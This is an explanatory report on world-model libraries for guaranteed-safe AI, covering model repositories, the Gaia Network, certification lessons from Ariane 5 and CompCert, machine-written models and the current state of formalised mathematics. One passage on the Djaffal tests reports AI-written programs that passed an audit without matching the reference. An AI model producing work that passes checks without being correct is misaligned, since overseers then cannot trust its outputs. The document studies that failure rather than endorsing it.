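EMBL-EBI's September 2025 announcement, *BioModels data resource moves to the University of Florida*, cites sustainability and the institute's strategic priorities as reasons for handing over BioModels after nearly two decades. EMBL-EBI keeps an archive copy of the models. Rahuman Sheriff, who led the project there, continues to lead it as an affiliate of the university and expects the move to open new sources of funding. Neither institution's announcement gives a budget. Laubenbacher said that model builders are expensive to hire and that grants can fill the gap.

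The move also created work for developers whose programs fetch models from the repository. Sheriff (2026), in *BioModels Update*, asked them to change the address those programs use and warned that the old connections might stop working from 1 March. A model in an exchange format can remain usable after its host is gone, but software that depends on the host still has to be updated when the host moves.

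### Models of human behaviour

Researchers who model people have a looser arrangement. Many write agent-based models, which simulate individuals who each follow rules, to see what the group does. CoMSES Net, a network of researchers who model social and ecological systems, runs a public library where authors deposit the code of such models. Authors can request a peer review, and reviewers check whether the code is complete, documented and able to run. As in BioModels, this review does not test the model against the real world.

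The common standard here is the ODD protocol ("overview, design concepts, details"), a way of describing models in words. Volker Grimm and other ecologists proposed it in 2006, and modellers have revised it since. For a model of the households that draw water from the tank, the overview would start with the model's purpose, such as predicting peak demand, then list the entities (households, each with a number of residents and perhaps a garden) and the order of events in each simulated hour. The design concepts would explain, for example, whether households respond to a request to save water. The details would give the starting conditions, any outside data such as the weather, and the exact rule a household uses to decide whether to water its garden.

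A competent modeller could rebuild a simulation from a good ODD description, but a program generally couldn't import that description as it can an SBML file. SBML works because biochemists broadly agree on what a reaction is and how to write one, but social scientists have no comparable agreement on what a decision is. A single formal language wouldn't create that agreement, and adopting one too early could exclude good models, so a prose standard may be the right choice for now.

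Such a model would also be hard to use in the tank's safety proof. The proof needs a limit that real households stay within, even on the hottest day or during a rumour that the water is about to run out. If simulated households never drew more than 8 m³ an hour in 10,000 runs, that would only show how households behave under the modeller's rules. Measurements of real demand are better evidence for the limit than any number of simulations.

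### The Gaia Network

*Gaia Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea of separate, connected models to AI safety. It responds to the Open Agency Architecture, an earlier plan of Dalrymple's that relied on a detailed formal simulation of the world, and argues that demanding so much formal work in advance makes the plan hard to start. It proposes a web of causal models instead. Anyone could publish a model of the part of the world they know best, such as a farm or a supply chain. Rival models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicts best.

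The connection between models is statistical. The authors' follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, published in January 2024, takes the case of a plant geneticist who is testing a new strain of maize:

1. The geneticist links each parameter in her model, such as average yield, to an entry in a shared catalogue.
2. The network supplies a pooled estimate from all the other studies that use the same entry, and her model starts from it.
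3. Her field data update the estimate, and she publishes the new probability distribution without the data behind it.
4. Other models, including forecasts of the world's food supply, take in her result.

Participants choose how much weight to give each study, so their pooled estimates can differ. The network also credits each contribution with the uncertainty it removes elsewhere, and its designers hope this credit will eventually become a basis for payment. For AI safety, a gatekeeper would query the network to estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm. Such estimates are weaker than the proofs Dalrymple wanted. The proposal treats this safety use as a by-product, because farmers, companies and scientists would already have built the models for their own reasons.

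Digital Gaia, a company that one of the authors runs, built a prototype in 2023 with an organisation that manages farming and conservation projects in Colombia. Each node modelled one plot of land from satellite images and the projects' own reports, and shared what it learned with the others. The prototype left out the payment system and most of the machinery for deciding whom to trust. The company says pilot users keep asking for a finished product, which it lacked the money to build.

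Readers on LessWrong questioned whether anyone needs the network. One commenter had read the linked material and still couldn't think of anyone whose project it would make easier. He asked how it would differ from building the same tools today. An author answered that buyers of carbon credits have no independent way to check claims about a farm's soil, and that existing products are too closed to provide one. His co-author conceded that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage to anyone who joined. He expected companies to build separate applications first and to agree on a common protocol only once sharing had become valuable. BioModels had an easier start because a single entry is useful by itself.

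Another reader asked how the network would keep bad actors from using it to obtain dangerous knowledge. The reply was that methods for detecting collusion and modelling trust didn't follow from the design and nobody had developed them yet. It described them as feasible but a research bet.

The missing trust mechanisms matter especially for safety. The paper argues that errors in the network will disappear over time, because bad models only add noise and later evidence exposes them. Even if that is true over many years, a gatekeeper has to rely on the estimate available when it approves an action. Withholding the raw data also makes errors harder to spot. If five studies reuse one flawed set of measurements and publish only their conclusions, simple pooling would count them as five independent confirmations and assign high confidence to a wrong estimate.

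## The case for qualifying each model for a stated use

A formal library and a group of linked repositories would both publish models for strangers to use, so someone would have to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular job. For aircraft, reactors and medical devices, a regulator accepts a component for a stated use, based on evidence about that use, rather than as correct in general. A company that wants to use the component elsewhere has to make the case again.

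A component's safety depends partly on its surroundings, and its makers can't foresee all of them. Suppose a model of the water tank's pump is accurate to within 25%. That is good enough for a rough forecast of the electricity bill, but not for a proof that the tank never runs dry, because the real pump might deliver only 7.5 m³ an hour against a draw of 8. The consequences of an error also differ between uses, so evidence that was sufficient for one may be too weak for another.

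### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European launcher Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the independent inquiry board, traced the loss to a component that had worked well on the previous launcher, Ariane 4.

The component was the inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that measures the rocket's orientation and motion. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby, and their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of that software aligns the sensors before launch and does nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. The feature had helped once, in 1989.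 Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

The alignment software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it to a 16-bit integer. That format can't hold a number above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow, and they protected four. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physics or a large safety margin kept these values small. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but horizontal speed builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

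About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, horizontal bias overflowed in the standby unit, which shut itself down as its specification required. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and broke apart. The shutdown rule came from a habit of treating every fault as a random hardware failure. Switching to a spare is the right response to that kind of failure, but it doesn't fix a design error when the spare runs the same program on the same numbers.

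The project missed several chances to recheck the assumption. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The unit's specification didn't mention the restriction, and the source code gave no reason for leaving the variable unprotected. The project first planned to include the real units in whole-system simulations, but in 1992 it replaced them with software stand-ins, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

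The accident supports the certifiers' main claim, since the unprotected conversion was harmless on the launcher it was designed for. It also counts against their practice, because Ariane 5 had a thorough qualification process and its engineers still came to treat units as qualified in general rather than for a particular rocket. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended making every restriction on a unit's use explicit and including trajectory data in specifications and tests.

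### How the rules handle reuse

*Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), turns that lesson into a procedure that companies may follow to reuse an operating system or software library in several aircraft systems. It refers to DO-178B, the standard for airborne software at the time. DO-178C has since replaced that standard, but the FAA still lists the circular as active.

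1. The developer lists every objective of the standard that applies. For each one, the developer states whether the component meets it fully, partly or not at all, which assumptions that claim depends on, and what work remains for others.
2. The developer supplies the evidence, including known defects and an analysis of any behaviour that could harm the system around the component.
3. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, shows that the assumptions hold there. It also does the work that depends on the particular system, such as timing analysis and tests on the actual hardware.
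4. The FAA examines the component as part of a real project. It writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved the aircraft or equipment that contains the component.
5. The next integrator starts from that letter, looks into how the component has performed in service and validates the assumptions again. If the component is unchanged, stays within the letter's limitations and raises no new concerns, the FAA doesn't have to review its data a second time.

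The letter also emphasises that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. A later project can therefore reuse evidence about the component itself, but it needs new evidence that the component suits its surroundings. The FAA warns that the first applicant will probably spend more than usual and expects later ones to spend less. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing the cost against uncertain benefits.

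Some of the duties would be awkward for an open library. The developer has to keep a list of everyone who uses the component, share with them any reports of problems in service, and preserve the records in case it goes out of business. A website that allows anonymous downloads can't keep a list of its users.

A separate document, DO-330, covers tools, and AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* describes it as usable outside aviation too. Each tool falls under one of five levels, depending on what it could get wrong and how critical the software is. For the most critical software, a compiler falls under level 1, the strictest, because it could insert an error into the aircraft's program. A checker that could only miss an error falls under level 5, or level 4 if engineers use its results to skip other checks. A proof assistant in a world-model library would probably belong at level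 4, because its proofs are meant to replace some of the testing.

Other industries also divide the work between the maker of a part and its user.

| Standard | What someone reuses | What the new user has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | A "safety element out of context", which its maker developed for an assumed vehicle with assumed safety requirements | The assumptions match the real vehicle. If they don't, someone has to change the part or the vehicle's design |
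| IEC 61508 (industrial safety systems) | A "proven in use" component, with a record of past operation | The past conditions were close enough to the new ones, and the record is long enough |
| IEC 62304 (medical device software) | "Software of unknown provenance", which nobody wrote for a medical device or which lacks adequate development records | What the software must do, what it needs in order to run, and, for riskier devices, whether its published defects matter there |

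Of these, the "proven in use" route is the most tempting for a popular library because every user adds to the record, but it can require an impractical amount of failure-free operation. For a safety function that operates continuously, the highest level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years for one machine. Those hours also have to come from conditions similar to the intended use. The inertial unit had a good record on Ariane 4, but none of those flights had Ariane 5's trajectory.

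### Judging the credibility of a model

Those rules concern software, but people who assess a model also need a way to decide how much error is acceptable. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a method for medical devices in 2018, in its V&V 40 standard. The modeller first states the question the model should help answer and the model's "context of use", which is its exact role in answering that question. They then rate the model's risk, which combines how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence the standard calls for on each of thirteen factors, ranging from numerical errors in the code to how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use.

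The US Food and Drug Administration built on this approach in its November 2023 guidance on computational models in device submissions. The guidance accepts a wider range of evidence, including results from laboratory tests, patients and the model's own calibration. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. NASA's standard likewise bases the rigour required on how much a decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be. Nuclear engineers similarly validate criticality-safety calculations for particular kinds of fuel arrangement.

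Under these standards, a model can be credible for one use and not for another. Suppose the water company uses its pump model to decide when to send a mechanic. The gauge on the tank would soon reveal a mistake, so a little evidence is enough. If the company then wants to use the same equations and data to justify removing the overflow alarm, it needs much more evidence, because there would be no safeguard if the model were wrong. Similarly, Mohr's heart-fibre model, which was right about four experiments in five, is useful for choosing which drugs to test further but would be a poor reason to skip the tests.

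### What a proof was worth to certifiers

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine instructions. Ordinary compilers occasionally produce wrong instructions from correct source code without warning. CompCert has a proof, written in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), that the code it generates behaves only in ways the source program allows. The proof has 100,000 lines and took six person-years. Few reusable components have a stronger formal guarantee, so CompCert's history shows how much credit certifiers will give a proof.

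Xavier Leroy, who leads the project, described the aircraft industry's early reaction in *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?* (2014). Engineers liked that a proof could complement testing and reduce retesting after each change. But when they asked whether he had a certification plan, they weren't satisfied with his answer that he had proved the compiler correct in Coq. He concluded that "a formal verification is not a certification." At the time nobody had tried to qualify a C compiler, and Leroy thought it might not be worth the money.

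One objection was that CompCert's proof doesn't cover all of the steps that read the C text, or the later steps that turn its output into a finished program. This matters because people have found bugs in CompCert, including some that could produce wrong code without warning. Industry engineers were fairly comfortable with Coq as a checker, because other programs can recheck its proofs, but they were highly suspicious of the feature that turns Coq definitions into a running program. Working habits also clashed, because mathematicians usually write a definition and then immediately prove things about it, while certifiers prefer separate teams for development and verification.

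The first reported qualification of the CompCert compiler was in nuclear power. MTU, a German manufacturer, makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators when a nuclear plant loses its grid supply. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe how MTU qualified CompCert for the engines' control software under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. As with any critical tool, MTU asked for a structured development process, experience of its use, and validation. It also added evidence for the parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover.

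| Part of the process | Does the proof cover it? | Extra evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the C files, with the ordinary compiler gcc | No | A test suite, and strict coding rules with an automatic checker |
| Reading the C text | Partly | A public validation suite |
| Translating and optimising | Yes | The same suite exercises it as well |
| Assembling and linking, also with gcc | No | Valex, a program that compares the finished executable with CompCert's output |
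| Source code whose behaviour C leaves undefined | No | Astrée, an analyser that can prove the absence of such errors |

Astrée and Valex then needed qualification too, and MTU still tested the software on a simulator and on a real engine. But the proof, unlike testing, allowed MTU to switch on compiler optimisation, which it had left off in its previous compiler for fear that the optimiser might introduce errors. Kästner and colleagues calculated that the worst-case processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert.

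Aviation followed in early 2026, when AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, qualified it for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. According to AbsInt's announcement, carried in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time anyone could claim certification credit under DO-178C for using a compiler. Proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled program. The CompCert project's website calls the qualification "a huge effort", with guidance from Airbus. Neither source says how much testing it saves. The qualification came eighteen years after CompCert's first public release, even though CompCert's specification, the C language, already had an international standard, and a model of a pump or a patient has no such document to conform to.

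### What a library entry would need

For a certifier to accept a world model from a library, the entry would need more than the contract, domain of validity and evidence described earlier. It would have to include at least:

- the uses for which someone has already accepted the model, with the assumptions and limitations that applied each time;
- for each claim, whether the evidence is complete and what the user still has to do;
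- an analysis of what each known defect could do to a system that contains the model;
- the exact versions of the tools that checked the proofs, and the qualification status of those tools;
- a review of the definitions by people who didn't write them, preferably with a version of the model that they can run and compare with measurements;
- an organisation that keeps the records, knows who the users are and tells them about new defects.

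Qualifying each model for a stated use takes a lot of work, but a formal library could reduce part of it. Integrators now have to search documents for a component's assumptions and check each one by hand. If the component had a machine-checked contract, the proof checker would find the assumptions, and the new user would have to prove each one or explicitly assume it.

For Ariane's inertial unit, the contract would have required horizontal bias to stay within the range of a 16-bit integer. On Ariane 5, the checker would have required a proof that the new trajectory met this condition, and no such proof could exist. The partners might still have left the trajectory out, but then someone would have had to record the condition as an assumption that reviewers could see. Contracts would also make updates less work. If a new version of the tank's pump still meets the old contract, the proof about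 the tank remains valid, and only the evidence about the pump needs renewing.

How much work this would save depends on how much of it is checking documents. Much of what the FAA leaves to the integrator is testing on real equipment, which no contract can replace. The share of such testing is probably larger for world models, because of conditions like the limit on the pump's wear. A contract also contains only the assumptions its author noticed. The Ariane engineers had identified the risky variable, so they could have written down its limit, but they could not have done so for a hazard they had never thought of. Nor does a contract record how much depends on the model's answer. If the water company moves its pump model from scheduling repairs to replacing an alarm, every condition in the contract may still hold, but V&V 40 would call for more validation.

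## The case for writing models on demand, and doubts about formal models

The three plans described so far assume that a good model is hard enough to build that it is worth keeping. If an AI system could write one in minutes, a water company could order a model of its own pump for the question at hand and delete it afterwards. Nobody would reuse a component outside the conditions it was made for, as the Ariane engineers did, or have to maintain a catalogue. A similar expectation contributed to ARIA's decision to cancel its machine-learning track.

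Other critics think that nobody, human or machine, can formalise living things and human behaviour well enough to support strong guarantees.

### How an AI system writes a world model

A language model can write a world model as a computer program, for example one that calculates the tank's volume a minute after the pump starts. A probabilistic program also makes random draws. It might draw each hour's demand from a distribution fitted to meter readings, and running it many times shows how often the tank gets low.

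In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes running the language model in a loop with a verifier. His example is a warehouse robot that delivers packages and finds a corridor blocked.

1. The language model revises the robot's specification, which originally assumed that the corridor was open.
2. It writes a program that describes the changed warehouse in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models.
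3. A model checker, which analyses the model's possible behaviours systematically instead of sampling some of them, tests the program against the specification and may return a counterexample.
4. The language model corrects the program, the robot acts on it, and the new observations start the next round.

Delgrange reports no experiment with this loop. He warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that checking may be too slow to repeat often, and that small errors in the specification can grow from round to round. He also wants agents to keep their models and to assemble verified fragments of them for new tasks, so his plan needs some kind of store.

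### Inferring a distribution over many models

Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, has proposed an AI system that would learn a probability distribution over the many theories that fit the data, instead of relying on one model. It would use this distribution to estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if that chance were too high. The trained system and its data would persist, but nobody would need to store the individual theories.

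Suppose the system considers three theories of the town's maximum water demand. It gives 90% probability to 8 m³ an hour, 9% to 9 m³, and 1% to 11 m³, which is more than the pump delivers. The tank has a 50% chance of running dry this weekend under the last theory and no chance under the others, so the probability-weighted average risk is 0.5%. A cautious guardrail would instead use the plausible theory with the highest risk, and Bengio has worked with colleagues on bounds of this kind. Its estimate would be 50% if a theory with 1% probability counts as plausible, and zero if it doesn't. Neither method gives a reliable estimate if the town's real behaviour fits none of the three theories.

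Delgrange describes a related method, safe policy improvement, in which an agent keeps a set of models consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every model in the set. This works for small problems with plenty of data, but researchers have not yet scaled it to general ones.

### Tests of machine-written models

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to turn written rules into programs for three invented worlds: a software project that accumulates bugs, a shared orchard and a triage queue. They accepted a program if it had the right form and ran without breaking the world's invariants (conditions that must always hold). A second language model could also criticise the program.

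The accepted programs exactly matched hand-written reference versions in all 24 runs of 20 steps. When the language model predicted each next state directly from the same rules, it completed no run without a mistake. In the software world, its first mistake came after 1.4 steps on average. Its errors accumulate as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula, whereas a program applies the same rule every time. If the rule is wrong, though, the program is wrong whenever the rule applies.

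The acceptance checks don't reliably catch wrong rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues used an even smaller language model, the checks passed every program, although none was correct in all its branches. For the tank, the invariants might be that the volume is never negative and that it changes by inflow minus draw. A program that sets the pump's rate to 12 m³ an hour instead of 10 satisfies both.

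Much of the success also came from the written rules. Without them, and with only 1,000 recorded transitions to learn from, the language model's accuracy on test cases fell from 100% to 43%. Two larger models scored 33% and 43%. The data were inadequate because random actions rarely put the software project deep enough into debt to show how debt causes bugs. In another test, a program chose the actions that would best distinguish between 108 candidate rules. It found the right rule after about 11 actions on average, while random actions failed to find it in two of five trials. This approach depends on being able to experiment freely, which few modellers can do with a town's water supply or a patient.

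Accuracy also fell as the worlds became more complicated, from 100% with four interacting rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. The language model was small enough to run on a laptop, so today's strongest models can presumably handle many more rules. But in the nine-game test by Djaffal and colleagues, strong models also wrote programs that passed the audit without matching the reference. Schwoebel and colleagues ran many of their tests only once, and six of the eleven authors work for Quome, the company whose modelling software they used. The team also used Claude to run the experiments and draft the paper.

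An agent may not need an executable model. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. He ran four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games. The first had to keep only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The third also received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth also had tools for replaying its recorded moves in the program and checking that every cell of the predicted screen matched the real one. Scores have a maximum of 100 and combine levels completed with the number of moves used, relative to human players.

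| Language model and effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not run | not run | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not run | not run | 98.8 |

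A stronger language model often helped more than any change in how the agent recorded its theory. Maintaining a program did not reliably help, and GPT-5.5 did better with a description alone. The version with replay always ranked first, but with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the description-only version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the replay and description-only versions both completed all 183 levels.

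Rodionov ran each game only once per setting. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games. The description-only agent could still write throwaway scripts. The version with replay also had templates and other tools, so replay alone may not explain its lead.

These results support writing models on demand for tasks where mistakes do little harm. The agents carried no files or notes from one game to the next, and with GPT-5.6 Sol they still completed all or nearly all of the levels. A wrong theory in a game wastes some moves, but engineers can't test a theory about a reactor by letting the reactor fail. A safety proof needs a precise model, which a written description doesn't provide. A perfect replay shows only that the program agrees with moves already made.

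### What people would still have to share

Even if AI systems wrote every model, their users would still need shared proof checkers, simulators, and measurements of real pumps and patients. Simulators can contain errors even after years of use, as the BioModels comparison found.

Generated models also need good tests, preferably written by someone other than the model's author. Schwoebel and colleagues found that a method that only memorised past transitions reproduced all eight of its test runs exactly, but was right on only 30% of cases designed to exercise every rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, argues that simulated evaluations provide little evidence unless the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test, and that components that share data can fail together.

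One easy check is to generate a model many times and compare the results. In a test with 30 programs, Schwoebel and colleagues found that flagging disagreement with the majority caught every error, with no false alarms. They caution that the check would fail if all the generators misread the same ambiguous rule, which is a real possibility when most companies use the same few language models.

Auditing is the strongest reason to keep models for reuse. The BioModels curators needed about a week to check each published model. A company that generated a new model for each of fifty decisions would need fifty audits, while a stored component needs one full audit and then a check of its assumptions at each use. AI systems may greatly reduce the work of auditing, but someone would have to show that they catch the mistakes that matter. Certifiers also ask for a service history and a list of known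 defects, which a new model lacks.

AI could therefore be more useful for filling a library than for replacing one. The Gaia Network's developers have suggested starting a component library by using language models to extract causal models from scientific papers. Groups of experts would then work on models with AI assistance. The developers say their experiments with both methods succeeded, but they give no figures. Many papers omit parameter values, as the BioModels curators found. If a language model filled these gaps with plausible guesses, it could make things worse, because a wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one.

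### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes the hopes of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson values formal verification of software but argues that it won't yield strong guarantees against the main AI threats in the near term.

Dickson starts from the fact that people prove theorems about symbols, while safety concerns the physical world. NASA's engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool gave them confidence that bugs would not make the software fail, but nobody proved that the rover would land. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Car makers have spent heavily on self-driving vehicles without being able to prove that the vehicles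 won't crash. He argues that if proofs of this kind were practical, someone would already have produced some for their commercial value.

Many of the threats that worry AI researchers are also far more complicated than a landing. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a whole human body over years. By his account, the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because nobody can know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context.

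Even a perfect model needs data on its starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he sees little sign that it will supply such data or the missing models. A human-level system would face the same problems that experts have worked on for decades, and he thinks it would be too late to wait for a superhuman one.

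His last objection concerns the claim that anyone can check a proof. A laboratory that buys a DNA synthesiser with a safety proof can check the proof, but it also needs to know that its machine matches the one the proof describes, with no defects or hidden back doors. That requires continual inspection.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

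### Omohundro's answer

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He noted that engineers already have precise models of their fields. A typical handbook of mechanical design contains equations for gears, bearings and springs, and tables of measured values such as the loads at which ball bearings wear out. Engineers use these to calculate limits on the chance of failure. Omohundro wants to put such models into a proof assistant like Lean and check the calculations by proof. The result would amount to a library of engineering components.

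Omohundro also denies that a proof requires a full simulation. For example, one can prove that the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, so the weight never travels beyond a certain distance, however long it swings. Other proofs use ranges that are certain to contain the true value, though simple methods can make these ranges wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, the crudest method concludes that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. He expects better AI provers to find much tighter limits.

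His most useful idea for the water tank is that engineers can design a system so that they can prove it is safe. Nobody can prove that households will never want more than 8 m³ an hour, but the company could fit a valve that lets no more than 8 through. The proof would then need a model of the valve instead of a model of people. On a hot day, though, some households would get less water than they want. Dickson's last objection still applies, because somebody has to check that the valve is in place and working.

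Dickson's argument is weakest where he assumes that a guarantee needs a complete simulation. A reader of his essay objected that the proposals include narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That proof needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. It doesn't cover new pathogens that aren't on the list, however. Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped to bound the risk of harmful uses more generally, and Dickson's objection remains strong against that broader aim.

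Even if physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, as Omohundro replies, nobody can calculate from particle physics how a patient will respond to a virus, so modellers depend on experiments. The handbooks he cites are good evidence that formal models work for pumps and beams, which engineers design partly to be predictable, but poor evidence that they would work for diseases or voters.

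Hostile action weakens the case even for engineered parts, as Omohundro himself stresses. Chip designers normally treat a memory cell as holding exactly 0 or 1. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain cells over and over until neighbouring ones flip, which can expose secret keys. The designers' model was accurate enough until somebody looked for conditions in which it failed. Omohundro proposes also modelling the cells' electrical behaviour and proving that programs never produce the dangerous access patterns. That would work for Rowhammer if the electrical model were right, but a library can't include a weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

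### Questions in dispute

The disagreements concern five questions. The first is what people can formalise, with Omohundro starting from engineering handbooks and Dickson from viruses and misinformation. The second is whether composition preserves correctness. Advocates of a formal library hope to build proofs about large systems from proofs about their parts, while certifiers make every integrator examine the whole again. The third is how errors spread. The Gaia Network's developers expect later evidence to expose bad models, but a shared mistake could reach many users before then. The fourth is whether users can keep up with updates to the models they store. Writing a new model each time appeals partly because it avoids that work. The fifth is who will maintain shared models, and the candidates so far include volunteers, paid curators, companies with a legal duty to keep records, and AI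 agents.

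## How much physics, biology and behaviour is formalised so far

Omohundro and Dickson disagree about how much of the world people can formalise. The answer depends partly on what proof assistants already contain, because a modeller who first has to formalise probability theory is unlikely to ever model the pump.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that Mathlib had 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems on 24 September 2026. Isabelle has a built-in analysis library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of separately written contributions. Rocq has several analysis libraries, not all of which are compatible with each other.

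*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) describes a control-theory library being built on mathlib and counts mathlib's single set of definitions as an advantage. Doll and Shames have an interest in that view, but users of the other systems also report problems with libraries that lack one. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) notes that an Isabelle team found it a major challenge to combine large libraries developed by different people. In Rocq, a proof about an inverted pendulum assumed the basic facts about differential equations, and Rocq's existing theory rested on incompatible foundations. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2026) presents a new theory that makes those assumptions unnecessary.

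### Probability and random motion

All three systems have measure theory, the general theory of integration on which modern probability rests. It lets modellers define Markov kernels, which give each state a probability distribution over the next state, and Lean's mathlib includes these kernels. A world model in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues is nondeterministic, giving each state and action a set of such distributions. Lean can express that type in one line, and Isabelle's archive contains a theory of decision processes with a set of distributions for each state.

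Continuous random variation took longer to formalise. Modellers in physics, biology and finance use Brownian motion, a path that wanders continuously at random. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, constructed it after adding tools that mathlib lacked, such as multidimensional normal distributions. An Isabelle version appeared to be unfinished.

A stochastic integral adds up the effects of such a path, and Itô's formula is its counterpart to the chain rule of ordinary calculus. Coelho (2026), in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, built both on that construction in about 7,900 lines, and believes they are the first in any proof assistant. His formula requires bounded derivatives, which excludes even f(x) = x². The larger library around it, described in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026),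 allows functions that grow exponentially, but its general two-dimensional formula is still incomplete. A model in which two noisy quantities, such as temperature and water demand, influence each other would need that formula. *Weak uniqueness for the stochastic heat equation with nondegenerate diffusion* (2026) adds more reusable tools, including a theorem that relates a random process to a version with a different drift.

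### Differential equations and rounding errors

An ordinary differential equation, like the tank's, describes how quantities change over time. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives conditions under which such an equation has exactly one solution from each starting point, for at least some time. Yin and Kudryashov proved it in Lean in a very general setting, and mathlib has accepted parts of their work. Their version doesn't calculate any numbers.

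Isabelle is further ahead than mathlib in numerical methods for differential equations. Its library includes Euler's method for approximating solutions, and *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE* (2026) lists later extensions such as verified reachability analysis, which calculates regions that the solutions are guaranteed to stay in. Safety proofs often need such a region, so Isabelle may currently be the better choice for a modeller who wants numerical bounds, although mathlib's theorems are more general.

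Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary across space, such as heat in a wall or air over a continent. Their solutions can have kinks, which mathematicians handle by working in collections of functions called Sobolev spaces. Armstrong and Kempe (2026), in *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean*, needed roughly 20,000 lines for the Sobolev library alone. They believe it is the first in any proof assistant to define these spaces on bounded regions through weak derivatives, the standard textbook approach. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) deals with equations that describe steady states, such as the final temperatures in a heated wall. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) covers part of the finite element method, which engineers use to solve such equations on a computer by dividing an object into small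 pieces.

Moving fluids are harder to formalise. Krippendorf and colleagues report that OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean formalisation, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A library component for a fluid would therefore have to state as a condition that a solution exists, or prove it for the case at hand.

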